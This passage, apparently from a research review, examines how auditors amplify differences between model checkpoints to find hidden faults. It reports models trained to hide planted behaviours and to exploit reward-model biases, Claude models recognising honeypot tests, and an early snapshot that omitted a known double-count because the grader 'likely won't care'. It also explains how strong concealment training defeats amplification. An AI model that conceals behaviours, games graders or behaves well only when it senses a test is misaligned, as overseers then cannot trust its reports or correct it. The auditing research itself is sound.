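Amplified answers may also show a different version of a fault from the one the model usually produces. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), which mixes two models' logits to estimate true failure rates, gives a toy example. If the less safe model calls users "numbskull" and the model under test usually says "buffoon", mixing in the less safe model brings out only "numbskull". Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of this mismatch when they amplified security failures in code.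 For 8 of 12 measured failure rates, at least 82% of the model's ordinary failures were programs that also appeared under amplification, but for three rates the share was 12% or less.

None of the three cases involves a shortcut from preference training. The nearest candidate comes from later work, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which compared the supervised fine-tuned and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on 120 user prompts. DPO sharply increased compliance with harmful requests, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. The 50-word limit in the birthday prompt may have played a similar role. The DPO run would make a good test of amplification because its fault is already known from ordinary sampling. The test would amplify the difference between the two checkpoints on prompts without distractors and check whether the compliance appears there too.

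An auditor without a starting checkpoint can amplify the effect of a prompt instead. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) mixes two of a model's next-token distributions, one with an instruction to show some behaviour and one without it. This beat the paper's baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, and the result gives little evidence of which training stage caused it.

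### Forecasting the end of a training run

The OLMo experiment suggests a use during training. If logits change steadily from step to step, then after a fraction f of the run they have made a fraction f of their total change, and amplifying with

α = 1/f − 1

gives the logits the model will have at the end. At 5% of the run this is α = 19. Goodfire's α = 20 corresponds to 105% of the run, so their amplified model can be read as a forecast of the finished one. It complied once in 25 answers, and the finished model complied once in 100. The forecast was four times too high, but it warned of a behaviour that 50,000 ordinary samples had missed, with 95% of the training still to come.

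A developer who got such a warning could stop the run or change the reward before paying for the rest. The warning is reliable only if the logits keep moving in the same direction at about the same speed, and the OLMo rates do not look steady. At 5% of the run, none of 50,000 answers complied, so the rate was probably below 1 in 16,700. By 30% it had risen at least 55-fold, to 1 in 300, and over the remaining 70% it only tripled. The top-p cut-off could produce this pattern even if the logits changed steadily, since compliance would stay at zero until its probability crossed the threshold and then appear suddenly.

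The nearly linear log-probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured are better evidence that this kind of training is steady. The evidence is stronger because tokens that changed more tended to follow a straight line more closely. The median R² across tokens was 0.83 in their main run but only 0.34 in supervised fine-tuning, where an early forecast would be much less reliable. They did not test RLHF with a learned reward model, so the forecast is unsupported for the type of training most likely to teach flattery.

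Their practical advice also conflicts with forecasting from the first 5%. They recommend measuring the direction of change from a checkpoint 20% to 30% of the way through the available steps, to avoid an unstable early phase, although they found results were not very sensitive to this choice. Many runs also raise the learning rate gradually at the start, so the first 5% of steps makes less than 5% of the change, and α = 19 falls short of the full change.

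Even when an early trend is steady, extrapolating from it can miss changes late in training. Wang and colleagues' extrapolated logits scored 44.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 41.9% for the ordinarily trained model. They suggest that extrapolation avoided some late damage, such as *entropy collapse*, in which a model's choices narrow to a few tokens. Avoiding this damage improves accuracy but makes the forecast worse, because the developer will release the damaged model.

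Reward hacking may be especially hard to forecast this way, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a model first finds a way to cheat the reward halfway through the run, the checkpoint at 5% may contain no trace of it, in which case no value of α will reveal it. A developer would have to repeat the amplification at intervals, each time using only the change since the last checkpoint, so that earlier learning does not obscure a new direction.

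## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Goodfire's researchers had a good idea of what to look for when they amplified their three models. In a stricter test, one group plants a fault in a model, and an auditor tries to find it without knowing what it is. The auditor is now often a language model, which makes the test easy to repeat with different tools.

### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

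*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models built for auditing, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, appear only in relevant contexts.

The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and taught it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They planted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen PRISM-4 behave this way.

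Models trained like this often admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite the answers without them, and trained on the result. One version used supervised fine-tuning and another used KTO, a preference method that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs. According to Anthropic's summary of the benchmark, document-trained models confessed on more than half of held-out prompts before this training, and KTO cut the rate to under 2% for both kinds of model.

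The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They trained one adapter to plant the behaviour and a second to conceal it, and added the two together. The weight change from Llama therefore includes both adapters. Weight amplification with α = 1 would double both, so the model might flatter more and also deny it more firmly.

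Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model by questioning it and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, so finding flattery this common does not require amplification. It exposed deference to users in only 17 of 64 audits, which leaves some room for a better method.

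### Keeping only the strongest pattern

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 study, tests two methods on these models. The first, *SVD rank truncation*, tries to separate the behaviour from its concealment. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each matrix of the weight change, with the strongest pattern first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The auditor keeps only the first pattern from each matrix, adds it to the starting checkpoint and questions the resulting model.

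Truncation removes the weaker patterns in a matrix, whereas weight amplification scales all of them by the same factor. If a matrix has three patterns with strengths 3, 1 and 1, truncating it to the strongest leaves 3, 0 and 0, and amplifying it with α = 1 gives 6, 2 and 2. Because amplification preserves the patterns' relative strengths, it cannot remove a concealment that has its own pattern.

A longer write-up of the method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why the researchers expected it to work. They measured each matrix's *stable rank*, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It equals 1 when a matrix has a single pattern, and is about 1.2 in the example above. In the adapter they examined first, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the strongest pattern held the planted behaviour and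 the weaker ones held the concealment.

They call this speculative, because training does not have to store two lessons in separate patterns. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two adapters one after the other, so they could test the guess by checking which adapter the strongest pattern comes from.

The researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts about unusual traits. They passed the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and repeated the experiment nine times. One model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Before truncation, its answer was that it sometimes hedged too much. After truncation, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

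| Method | Document-trained models | Transcript-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat (concealed by supervised fine-tuning) | 40% | about 34% |
| Best AuditBench tool | 83–87% | modest gain, mostly gone with KTO |
| SVD rank truncation | 85–98% | 18–38% |

Truncation does very well on document-trained models, but not much better than the best AuditBench tool, which does not need the starting checkpoint. The comparison is also rough, because GPT-5 may be a better guesser than Claude Haiku 4.5 and the write-up's worked example uses a smaller version of the benchmark built on Qwen 3 14B.

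The 18–38% scores are more relevant to preference training, which also teaches by example instead of by description. The write-up suggests two reasons why they were low. First, the 15 prompts ask a model to describe itself, and transcript-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time even before they learned concealment, compared with 59% for document-trained ones, so most would still rarely confess even if the concealment were removed perfectly. Second, their weight changes had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may share patterns. A fairer test would look for the behaviour itself in the truncated model's answers.

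A further obstacle with ordinary assistants is that preference training mainly teaches things other than shortcuts. The AuditBench adapters mostly learned one behaviour and its concealment, so it is plausible that the fault would dominate their weight change. In Sun and Troitskii's classifiers, the intended task occupied the largest patterns and the shortcuts were in the smaller ones, which truncation would have deleted.

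### Amplifying words that training has suppressed

The second method, *adversarial decoding*, applies logit diff amplification to a suspect model and a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. It is meant to recover words that concealment training has made too unlikely to sample.

This can work only if the concealment is incomplete. Suppose a revealing word starts 10 logits below a bland alternative, and planting the behaviour raises it by 6. The result depends on how far concealment training then lowers it:

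| Lowered by | Net change from start | Trained model | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | +3 | 0.09% | 27% |
| 5 | +1 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 7 | −1 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

In all three cases, the trained model almost never uses the word. Amplification exposes it in the first case, barely helps in the second and hides it further in the third. If a developer trained concealment hard enough, amplification would therefore make the planted behaviour harder for an auditor to find.

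The AuditBench models seem to be closer to the first case. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplified decoding performed about as well as truncation. Amplified decoding also worked when the researchers used the suspect model with a safety prompt as the reference instead of the starting checkpoint. Unlike BLOOM-WILT, the prompt-based method described earlier, a general safety prompt does not require the auditor to specify a behaviour. The researchers call the method black-box because it does not use the network's internals, though an auditor still needs next-token logits.

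### Fifty-two imaginary reward-model biases

The planted behaviour closest to a preference shortcut is seeking high scores from a reward model. Anthropic researchers first built a model with this behaviour for a game in which four human teams looked for its hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later open version made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

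The model's training had three stages. The first used documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, all invented, such as favouring numbers written with a decimal place or recipes that contain chocolate. In the second stage, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by how many of the relevant biases they exploited. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The third stage used DPO again to teach the model not to reveal what it was doing.

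The second stage made the model exploit the biases more often, including five that the researchers had left out of the DPO data, so the model had learned something more general than the individual biases in that data. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers generalised less well. After the third stage, automated questioning almost never got the model to confess. Two other techniques also stopped working, including one that had the model write the user's next message.

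This resembles reward hacking more than anything in AuditBench does, but it is still artificial. The researchers trained the model on documents describing the biases before rewarding it for exploiting them, whereas models learn real shortcuts without such documents. The learning rate for the documents was also 40 times that of the DPO stages, so the documents probably account for most of the total weight change. Amplifying the total change might therefore mostly magnify the effects of the documents.

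Each stage has its own adapter, so researchers could run a better experiment by adding extra copies of the second adapter alone and counting how often the model exploits each bias as α rises. This would amplify a weight change from preference training that contains a known fault and precedes any concealment training. The five left-out biases would show whether amplification magnifies the general tendency to exploit biases or only the rewarded examples.

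The truncation researchers briefly tried their method on the 52-bias model. The auditor had only ten guesses. It identified none of the biases with one pattern per matrix and three with two or three patterns. With three patterns, it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. Stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench, as expected for a model that had learned many things. An auditor of such a model has to choose how many patterns to keep without knowing how many faults there are, and keeping too many lets the model conceal its faults again.

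### Reading the logits without sampling

Kocher and colleagues propose *Diff Mining*, which compares the same logits as amplified decoding but generates no text. With the recommended settings, the auditor runs the starting checkpoint and the trained model over the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the two models. The auditor then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. The most frequent tokens are clues to what the trained model learned.

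On the 52-bias model, the top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. They included "chocolate", "decimal" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. Several forms of "AI" ranked highest, which reflects the biases' common theme. The top tokens also varied with the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which relate to a supposed preference for colours in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems brought up a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

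Kocher and colleagues argue that Diff Mining avoids a problem with amplified sampling, which may produce incoherent text before α is large enough to draw a very unlikely token. Diff Mining can rank the token's increase directly, even if the token remains very unlikely, and the text it analyses stays coherent because people wrote it.

The argument is sound, but the experiments compare Diff Mining with a method based on internal activations, not with amplified sampling. Diff Mining clearly outperformed that method, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the planted subject.

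A list of tokens is also weaker evidence than an answer that shows the fault. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" on the list would know to test Kotlin code, but not that the model has learned to avoid a particular feature of the language. Finding tokens that match a third of the biases is easier for someone who already knows the biases, so this result is not comparable with the three biases that GPT-5 guessed without knowing them. The tokens may also reflect the documents from the first stage more than the habits from the second.

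Some preference shortcuts might not appear in Diff Mining's list. Training can make a model long-winded by lowering the logit of the stop token, but Diff Mining lists only tokens whose logits rose. No single word marks flattery, although the logits of "great" or "brilliant" might rise. The two methods could work well together, since an auditor could use Diff Mining to choose prompts and amplified sampling to see how the model responds to them.

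### Comparisons that do not amplify

Amplification has to compete with many other ways to compare two models. They differ greatly in the access they require.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| SVD rank truncation | Both models' weights |
| Amplified decoding | Logits from both models, or from one with and without a safety prompt |
| Diff Mining | Logits from both models |
| Monitoring with weight differences | Both models' weights, and activations while the model runs |
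| Spectral classification | The weight change, and labelled examples of other weight changes |
| Self-description adapter | The model's weights, and labelled weight changes to train the adapter |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The model's weights, and a suspected behaviour |
| Anthropic's diff tool | Internal activations from both models |
| Diffing agents and plain comparison | Chat access to both models |

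Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* monitors how closely a running model's activations align with the strongest output directions of the weight difference, and flags unusual values. The post *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* describes the same idea and reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use. In the published tests, the monitor stopped up to 100% of requests that contained a backdoor's trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. However, the monitor can flag a behaviour only when somebody triggers it.

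Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on the same five backdoors in a model with four billion weights. They converted each method's result into a ranked list of words and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. Diff Mining ranked a whale-related word first for a model that brought up whales, but the highest relevant word for a model that criticised one public figure was 116th. Their strongest weight-based method placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

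Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. One backdoor switched off refusals of harmful requests, and the weight-based methods ranked refusal words near the top. In the LoRA version, however, the methods ranked these words just as high for the control, so they had detected training about refusals rather than the backdoor. Each family of methods also had a blind spot that the other did not share, so the researchers recommend using both. In all their models, the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data, a far larger share than most accidental shortcuts would have.

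Other researchers try to classify a weight change without running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) produced 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Some were trained by DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour either harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier used features such as stable rank and the directions of the strongest patterns to separate these from healthy adapters. Its AUC was 1.00, meaning that every faulty adapter scored above every healthy one.

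But the healthy adapters all came from supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier could have learned to recognise DPO instead of harm. It also separated the two kinds of reversed preference perfectly, which is better evidence, but the test set had only about five adapters. When Paul applied the DPO-trained classifier to adapters made by a different method, including some meant to be sycophantic, the AUC was 0.00. The classifier rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. A developer would need labelled examples that come from its own training method and include the fault.

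*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3–25% of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. This separated seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B. When too many weights were trained, every model learned the behaviour and they could no longer be told apart. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) instead trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. This worked in two proof-of-concept settings, one of which was uncovering hidden behaviours.

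Most of these methods require two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that can compare unrelated models, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It breaks the models' internal activations into features and separates the features both models share from those found in only one. It isolated a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and rediscovered it in all five attempts. The researchers then strengthened and weakened the feature to confirm that it controlled the model's answers, so amplification is still useful here for checking a fault that has already been found. One comparison can produce thousands of features, and Anthropic notes that few may correspond to meaningful risks.

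The simplest approach is to compare the two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe the differences. When one model had been trained on risky financial advice, the comparison revealed that its answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496 and that it gave harmful advice, though this appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. This method was about as reliable as a more complex one that uses internal features from a separate reader model.

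In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an auditing agent writes its own prompts and sends them to both the original model and the changed one. When the planted change was subtle, an agent that could compare the two models almost always did better than one that saw only the changed model. One of these subtle changes made answers about 10% longer in certain situations. An auditor with both checkpoints should therefore try comparing their answers before amplifying the weight change, particularly if the suspected shortcut is length.

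Both teams failed on the same model, which had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later checked their prompts and found that few invited the assumption, and that the model rarely made it even on those. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the planted model, whose side effects were more noticeable than the intended fault. Running amplified sampling on prompts that invite the assumption, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding, would be a good test of whether it can find what plain comparison misses. However, it might also magnify the side effects.

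### Why rank needs a noise baseline

Several of these methods treat a few strong patterns in the weight change as a sign that training taught something specific. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that this can easily mislead. By one common measure, a supervised fine-tuning change to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B looked very diffuse, using 97% of the available directions, compared with 99.6% for a random matrix. By stable rank, the same change was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both results are correct because the change has a few strong patterns and a long tail of weak ones.

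Altaf fine-tuned the model on instructions, Wikipedia and computer code, and the weight changes were about equally concentrated. Text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated change. The low stable ranks in AuditBench therefore do not show by themselves that the adapters contain a hidden behaviour, even if they are lower than random noise would produce. An auditor would have to compare them with those of adapters of the same size trained on harmless data.

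In the most relevant experiment, Altaf trained one model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, about chance. Yet their weight changes had nearly the same size and stable rank, and the strongest directions of the two changes overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different random seeds.

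At least in this small model, with fairly weak preference learning, the strongest patterns in the weight change came mostly from the training process rather than the preferences. Truncating such a change to its dominant pattern would keep what the two models share and might discard the shortcut. Weight amplification would magnify the shared part along with everything else. The half-swapped model also serves as the randomly labelled control for answer length that the ExPO study lacked.

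## Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody plants faults in the assistants that companies release, so an auditor who amplifies one has no list of known faults to check the findings against. But any real fault came from ordinary training. Logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores, seems to have only one published use on such an assistant. Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025.

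### What Anthropic compared

The results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on the model's testing published alongside it. Anthropic compared the final model with an earlier training snapshot and, separately, with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In both comparisons, α = −1 gives the older model, α = 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and α = 1 adds one extra copy of the difference between their weights to Sonnet 4.5.

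The snapshot is the better reference for finding what the model learned in training, because the difference covers only the later part of one training process. Even that part may combine several techniques, since Anthropic's post-training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, among other methods. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is less precise because some of the difference comes from pretraining, as Sonnet 4.5 learned from web text up to July 2025, after Sonnet 4's release.

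Anthropic names only one dataset for the amplification work, Synthetic Honeypots, which contains invented scenarios where the model uses tools and has a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. It also amplified the model on other, unnamed evaluation datasets. Its wider study of the model's internals used seven more datasets: research sabotage, financial crimes, blackmail, questions about the model's opinions, a hand-written sycophancy test, and two controls made of random pretraining documents and generic chat questions.

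### Recognising a test

On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either older model to say that the situation was a test. Amplification made such remarks even more common and often moved them earlier in the answer.

In one published example, the model reads emails about a plan to split up the monitoring system it runs, and it could alter or delete files to protect itself. Sonnet 4 starts on the report it was asked to prepare, and Sonnet 4.5 analyses the plan's cost figures. The amplified model writes near the start that the scenario "appears designed to pressure" it. In another example, the model is $200,000 short of a revenue target and will lose its role if it misses. Sonnet 4.5 lists the facts before identifying the scenario as a test, while the amplified model does so almost immediately.

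Anthropic takes the first kind of example as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. Its logits already favor saying so more than Sonnet 4's do, and amplification makes this difference visible.

However, the behaviour was common even without amplification. In a later experiment on 100 honeypots, the unamplified model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time, so amplification could raise the rate by less than 20 percentage points. Anthropic had also seen the trend in ordinary transcripts. When it compared internal features (directions in the network's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts), features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most during training. Amplification therefore supported a finding Anthropic already had.

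To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal directions linked to recognising tests and reran the 100 honeypots. The rate of harmful actions rose from zero to 1–5% for most of the directions that had any effect, and to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random directions produced no harmful actions. Sonnet 4's ordinary rate was about 11%, so recognising the test explains some of the newer model's good behaviour but probably not all of it.

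The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned partly to behave well when a situation looks staged. That would be a shortcut in the sense used here, although Anthropic does not call it one or trace it to preference training.

This creates a problem for amplification as an audit method. Anthropic observes that models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are being tested. An amplified model that recognises tests sooner should therefore look safer on them, even if training has made it slightly more willing to misbehave outside tests. Anthropic does not report the amplified model's rate of harmful actions, which would have shown whether this happened.

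### Bluntness from correcting sycophancy

On the other datasets, the most notable effect was that the amplified model was blunter than both the snapshot and Sonnet 4. When a user stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably results from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and infers that reducing sycophancy too far could make a model rude.

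Those reductions were large. Anthropic measured sycophancy with five sets of prompts, including a hand-written set about users with severe mental illness or delusional thinking, and with longer simulated conversations. Sonnet 4.5 was significantly less sycophantic than earlier Claude models on all of these measures.

The Sonnet 4.5 result is the closest published case to using amplification to expose a side effect of correcting a preference shortcut. The model was a real product, sycophancy is one of the best-known shortcuts, and the bluntness was apparently unintended. Goodfire's case studies involved no preference shortcut, and the ExPO study was not a search for faults. However, amplification did not expose the sycophancy itself in Sonnet 4.5, and would tend to hide any that remained after training.

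It is also unclear how blunt the unamplified model was. Suppose we score an assistant's manner from −10 (hostile) to 10 (fawning), and training moves it from 4 to 0, the score the developer wants. If the score changes linearly, amplifying with α = 1 gives −4, so the amplified model is rude even though the released one is fine. Amplification will overshoot whenever training moves a trait towards a desired middle value.

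Some independent evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had overcorrected slightly. Anthropic ran automated investigations from 31 starting instructions, in which a language model played the user and retried conversations with small changes. When this user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, Claude gave the true figure as 25–40%, but when the user claimed 70%, Claude gave it as 5–25%. The ranges overlap only at 25%, so Claude's estimate seems to have depended on whether the user's figure was too low or too high. Anthropic links this contrarianism to the fall in sycophancy. The investigations found it without amplification, though arguing against extreme claims is a somewhat different fault from a blunt tone.

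Anthropic does not report how often the model gave blunt answers at any value of α, how strong the effect was, whether anyone found the answers rude, or whether they were more accurate. A follow-up could count blunt answers at several values of α, with some users who are wrong and others who are right. If amplification mostly made the model correct mistaken users, training had probably taught it to be more direct about errors, but if it also contradicted users who were right, training had taught it to disagree.

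### Later system cards

The Sonnet 4.5 card seems to be the only one that reports logit diff amplification. For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) compares training snapshots using only internal features. A feature for "blunt speech" became much more active over training, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to training against excessive sycophancy. The comparison thus found signs of the same side effect in another model without using amplification.

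Anthropic used features again for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that, on sycophancy tests, features for scepticism about supernatural claims grew stronger during training, and that the comparison revealed nothing particularly concerning. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists many analyses of the model's internals but none that uses amplification.

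By the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic had turned to natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into short descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes one result directly relevant to reward hacking. While auditing expenses, an early snapshot noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total with no note. Finding this took only one model, while amplification would have needed a second one for comparison and might not have revealed why the model left out the note.

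Other developers do not appear to have reported amplification in their system cards either. They may use it internally or mention it briefly in a card, but it is not a standard published test.

Anthropic has begun to measure how unpleasant its models are in ordinary conversations. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which it defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Across about 3,200 simulated investigations per model, Opus 5 was slightly more condescending than the three other recent models in the comparison, but less condescending than its own earlier snapshots. The Sonnet 5 result fits the trade-off that amplification had suggested. However, successive models differ in many ways, and neither result shows that reducing sycophancy changed the tone.

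### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sonnet 4.5's training reduced a shortcut. Five months before that model's release, OpenAI had strengthened one with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

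OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has published no experiment that separates the causes.

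OpenAI's usual checks before a release failed to stop the update:

| Check | What it covers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not track sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a few users | Users seemed to like the new model |
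| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

The A/B tests had a weakness here because they counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had just started to reward. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the test. Using a judge that favours long answers to decide whether an amplified model has improved creates the same problem.

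The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to the testers' vague unease. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and let qualitative concerns block a release.

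### Would amplification have caught it?

Nobody appears to have published an amplification test of this GPT-4o update. OpenAI had both versions of the model and could have run one, but outsiders could not. The researchers who built Anthropic's diff tool have reportedly suggested that such a tool could have caught the model's flattery in advance, but this is conjecture.

The natural test would have compared the new version with the one already in ChatGPT. It would have needed to amplify the combined update, because OpenAI suspects that the changes caused the harm in combination.

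Amplification might have helped here, even though the flattery was too common to need a search for rare behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old model flattered users in 15% of answers to a set of prompts and the new one in 30%. A tester who read ten answers from each would see one or two flattering answers from the old model and about three from the new one, and might well conclude that the new model felt slightly off. Under equal scaling of the log-odds, the rate would be 51% at α = 1 and 72% at α = 2, where the tester would see about seven flattering answers in ten and could hardly overlook them.

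A tester would need to grade about 120 answers from each version to distinguish 15% from 30% (for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level), but only 11 from each to distinguish 15% from 72%. That saves a person a lot of reading. But a language model can grade 240 answers for flattery in minutes, so amplification adds little once somebody has thought to measure sycophancy. It would have been valuable only if it had made people think of sycophancy.

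A convincing test would therefore give amplified answers to testers who did not know what to look for, and check whether they named flattery as the problem. They might have missed it, because amplification would also have exaggerated the changes in tone and style that were already distracting some testers, and those could have hidden the flattery. The choice of prompts would matter too, since sycophancy can rise on some questions and fall on others. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a test without stored memories could have missed part of the effect.

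The test would also need controls. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and it could amplify the ones that caused no trouble in the same way. If those versions also produced flattery at α = 2, flattery in the amplified new version would have given OpenAI no reason to hold back this update in particular. To show that the fault was in the new version itself, testers would also have to find the same kind of flattery, at a lower rate, in its unamplified answers.

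## False alarms, missed faults and true rates

An auditor might amplify an assistant's weight change and find that the amplified model flatters users in half its answers. Nobody will release that model, so the result matters only for what it implies about the unamplified one.

### Four explanations for one finding

Training may have taught the model a shortcut that the released version already shows at a low rate, which is what the auditor hopes to find. Training may instead have moved an intended trait to about the right level, and amplification then pushed it too far, as perhaps happened with Claude's bluntness. The amplified model may also have passed its coherence limit, like the code models that produced format errors at extreme coefficients. Or the judge may have mislabelled the answers.

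Even an automatic test can mislabel answers. In one of the tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues used, a model writes a function to read YAML files. An unsafe loader would let a malicious file run code, so the security test checks that the function rejects such a file. One version of the model failed this test 5 times in 50,000, and another failed 8 times in 100,000. In each failure, the function used the safe loader but did not catch the error it raised, so these rates measured poor error handling rather than the security hole.

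The four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the auditor should see |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut already present | The same behaviour in ordinary answers, more often than in the starting checkpoint's |
| Intended trait pushed too far | A milder form in ordinary answers, which the developer would accept |
| Damage | A sudden rise near the coherence limit, along with broken text |
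| Judge error | Flagged answers that look harmless when a person reads them |

A clean model for comparison also helps. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five models with planted faults, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, that appear only when the system prompt implies that nobody reviews the answers. Each has a matched control without the fault. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing the faults out, including writing the start of the model's answer and asking the model to play another character. Under these methods, the faulty and clean models showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. An auditor with only the faulty model might have taken its answers as proof that it had a planted fault.

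### A common scale for amplification

Each unit of α adds one extra copy of the weight change from training, which may be small or large. Suppose training raised the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 0.2 in model A and by 2.0 in model B, and both trained models choose each word half the time. At α = 5, model A says "Yes" 73% of the time and model B says it 99.995% of the time. Model B reaches 73% at α = 0.5. A report that a fault "appeared at α = 5" therefore means little unless we also know how much training changed the model.

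KL divergence measures that distance directly. For an amplified model p_α and a released model p_0, it is

D(α) = E[ log p_α(y) − log p_0(y) ]

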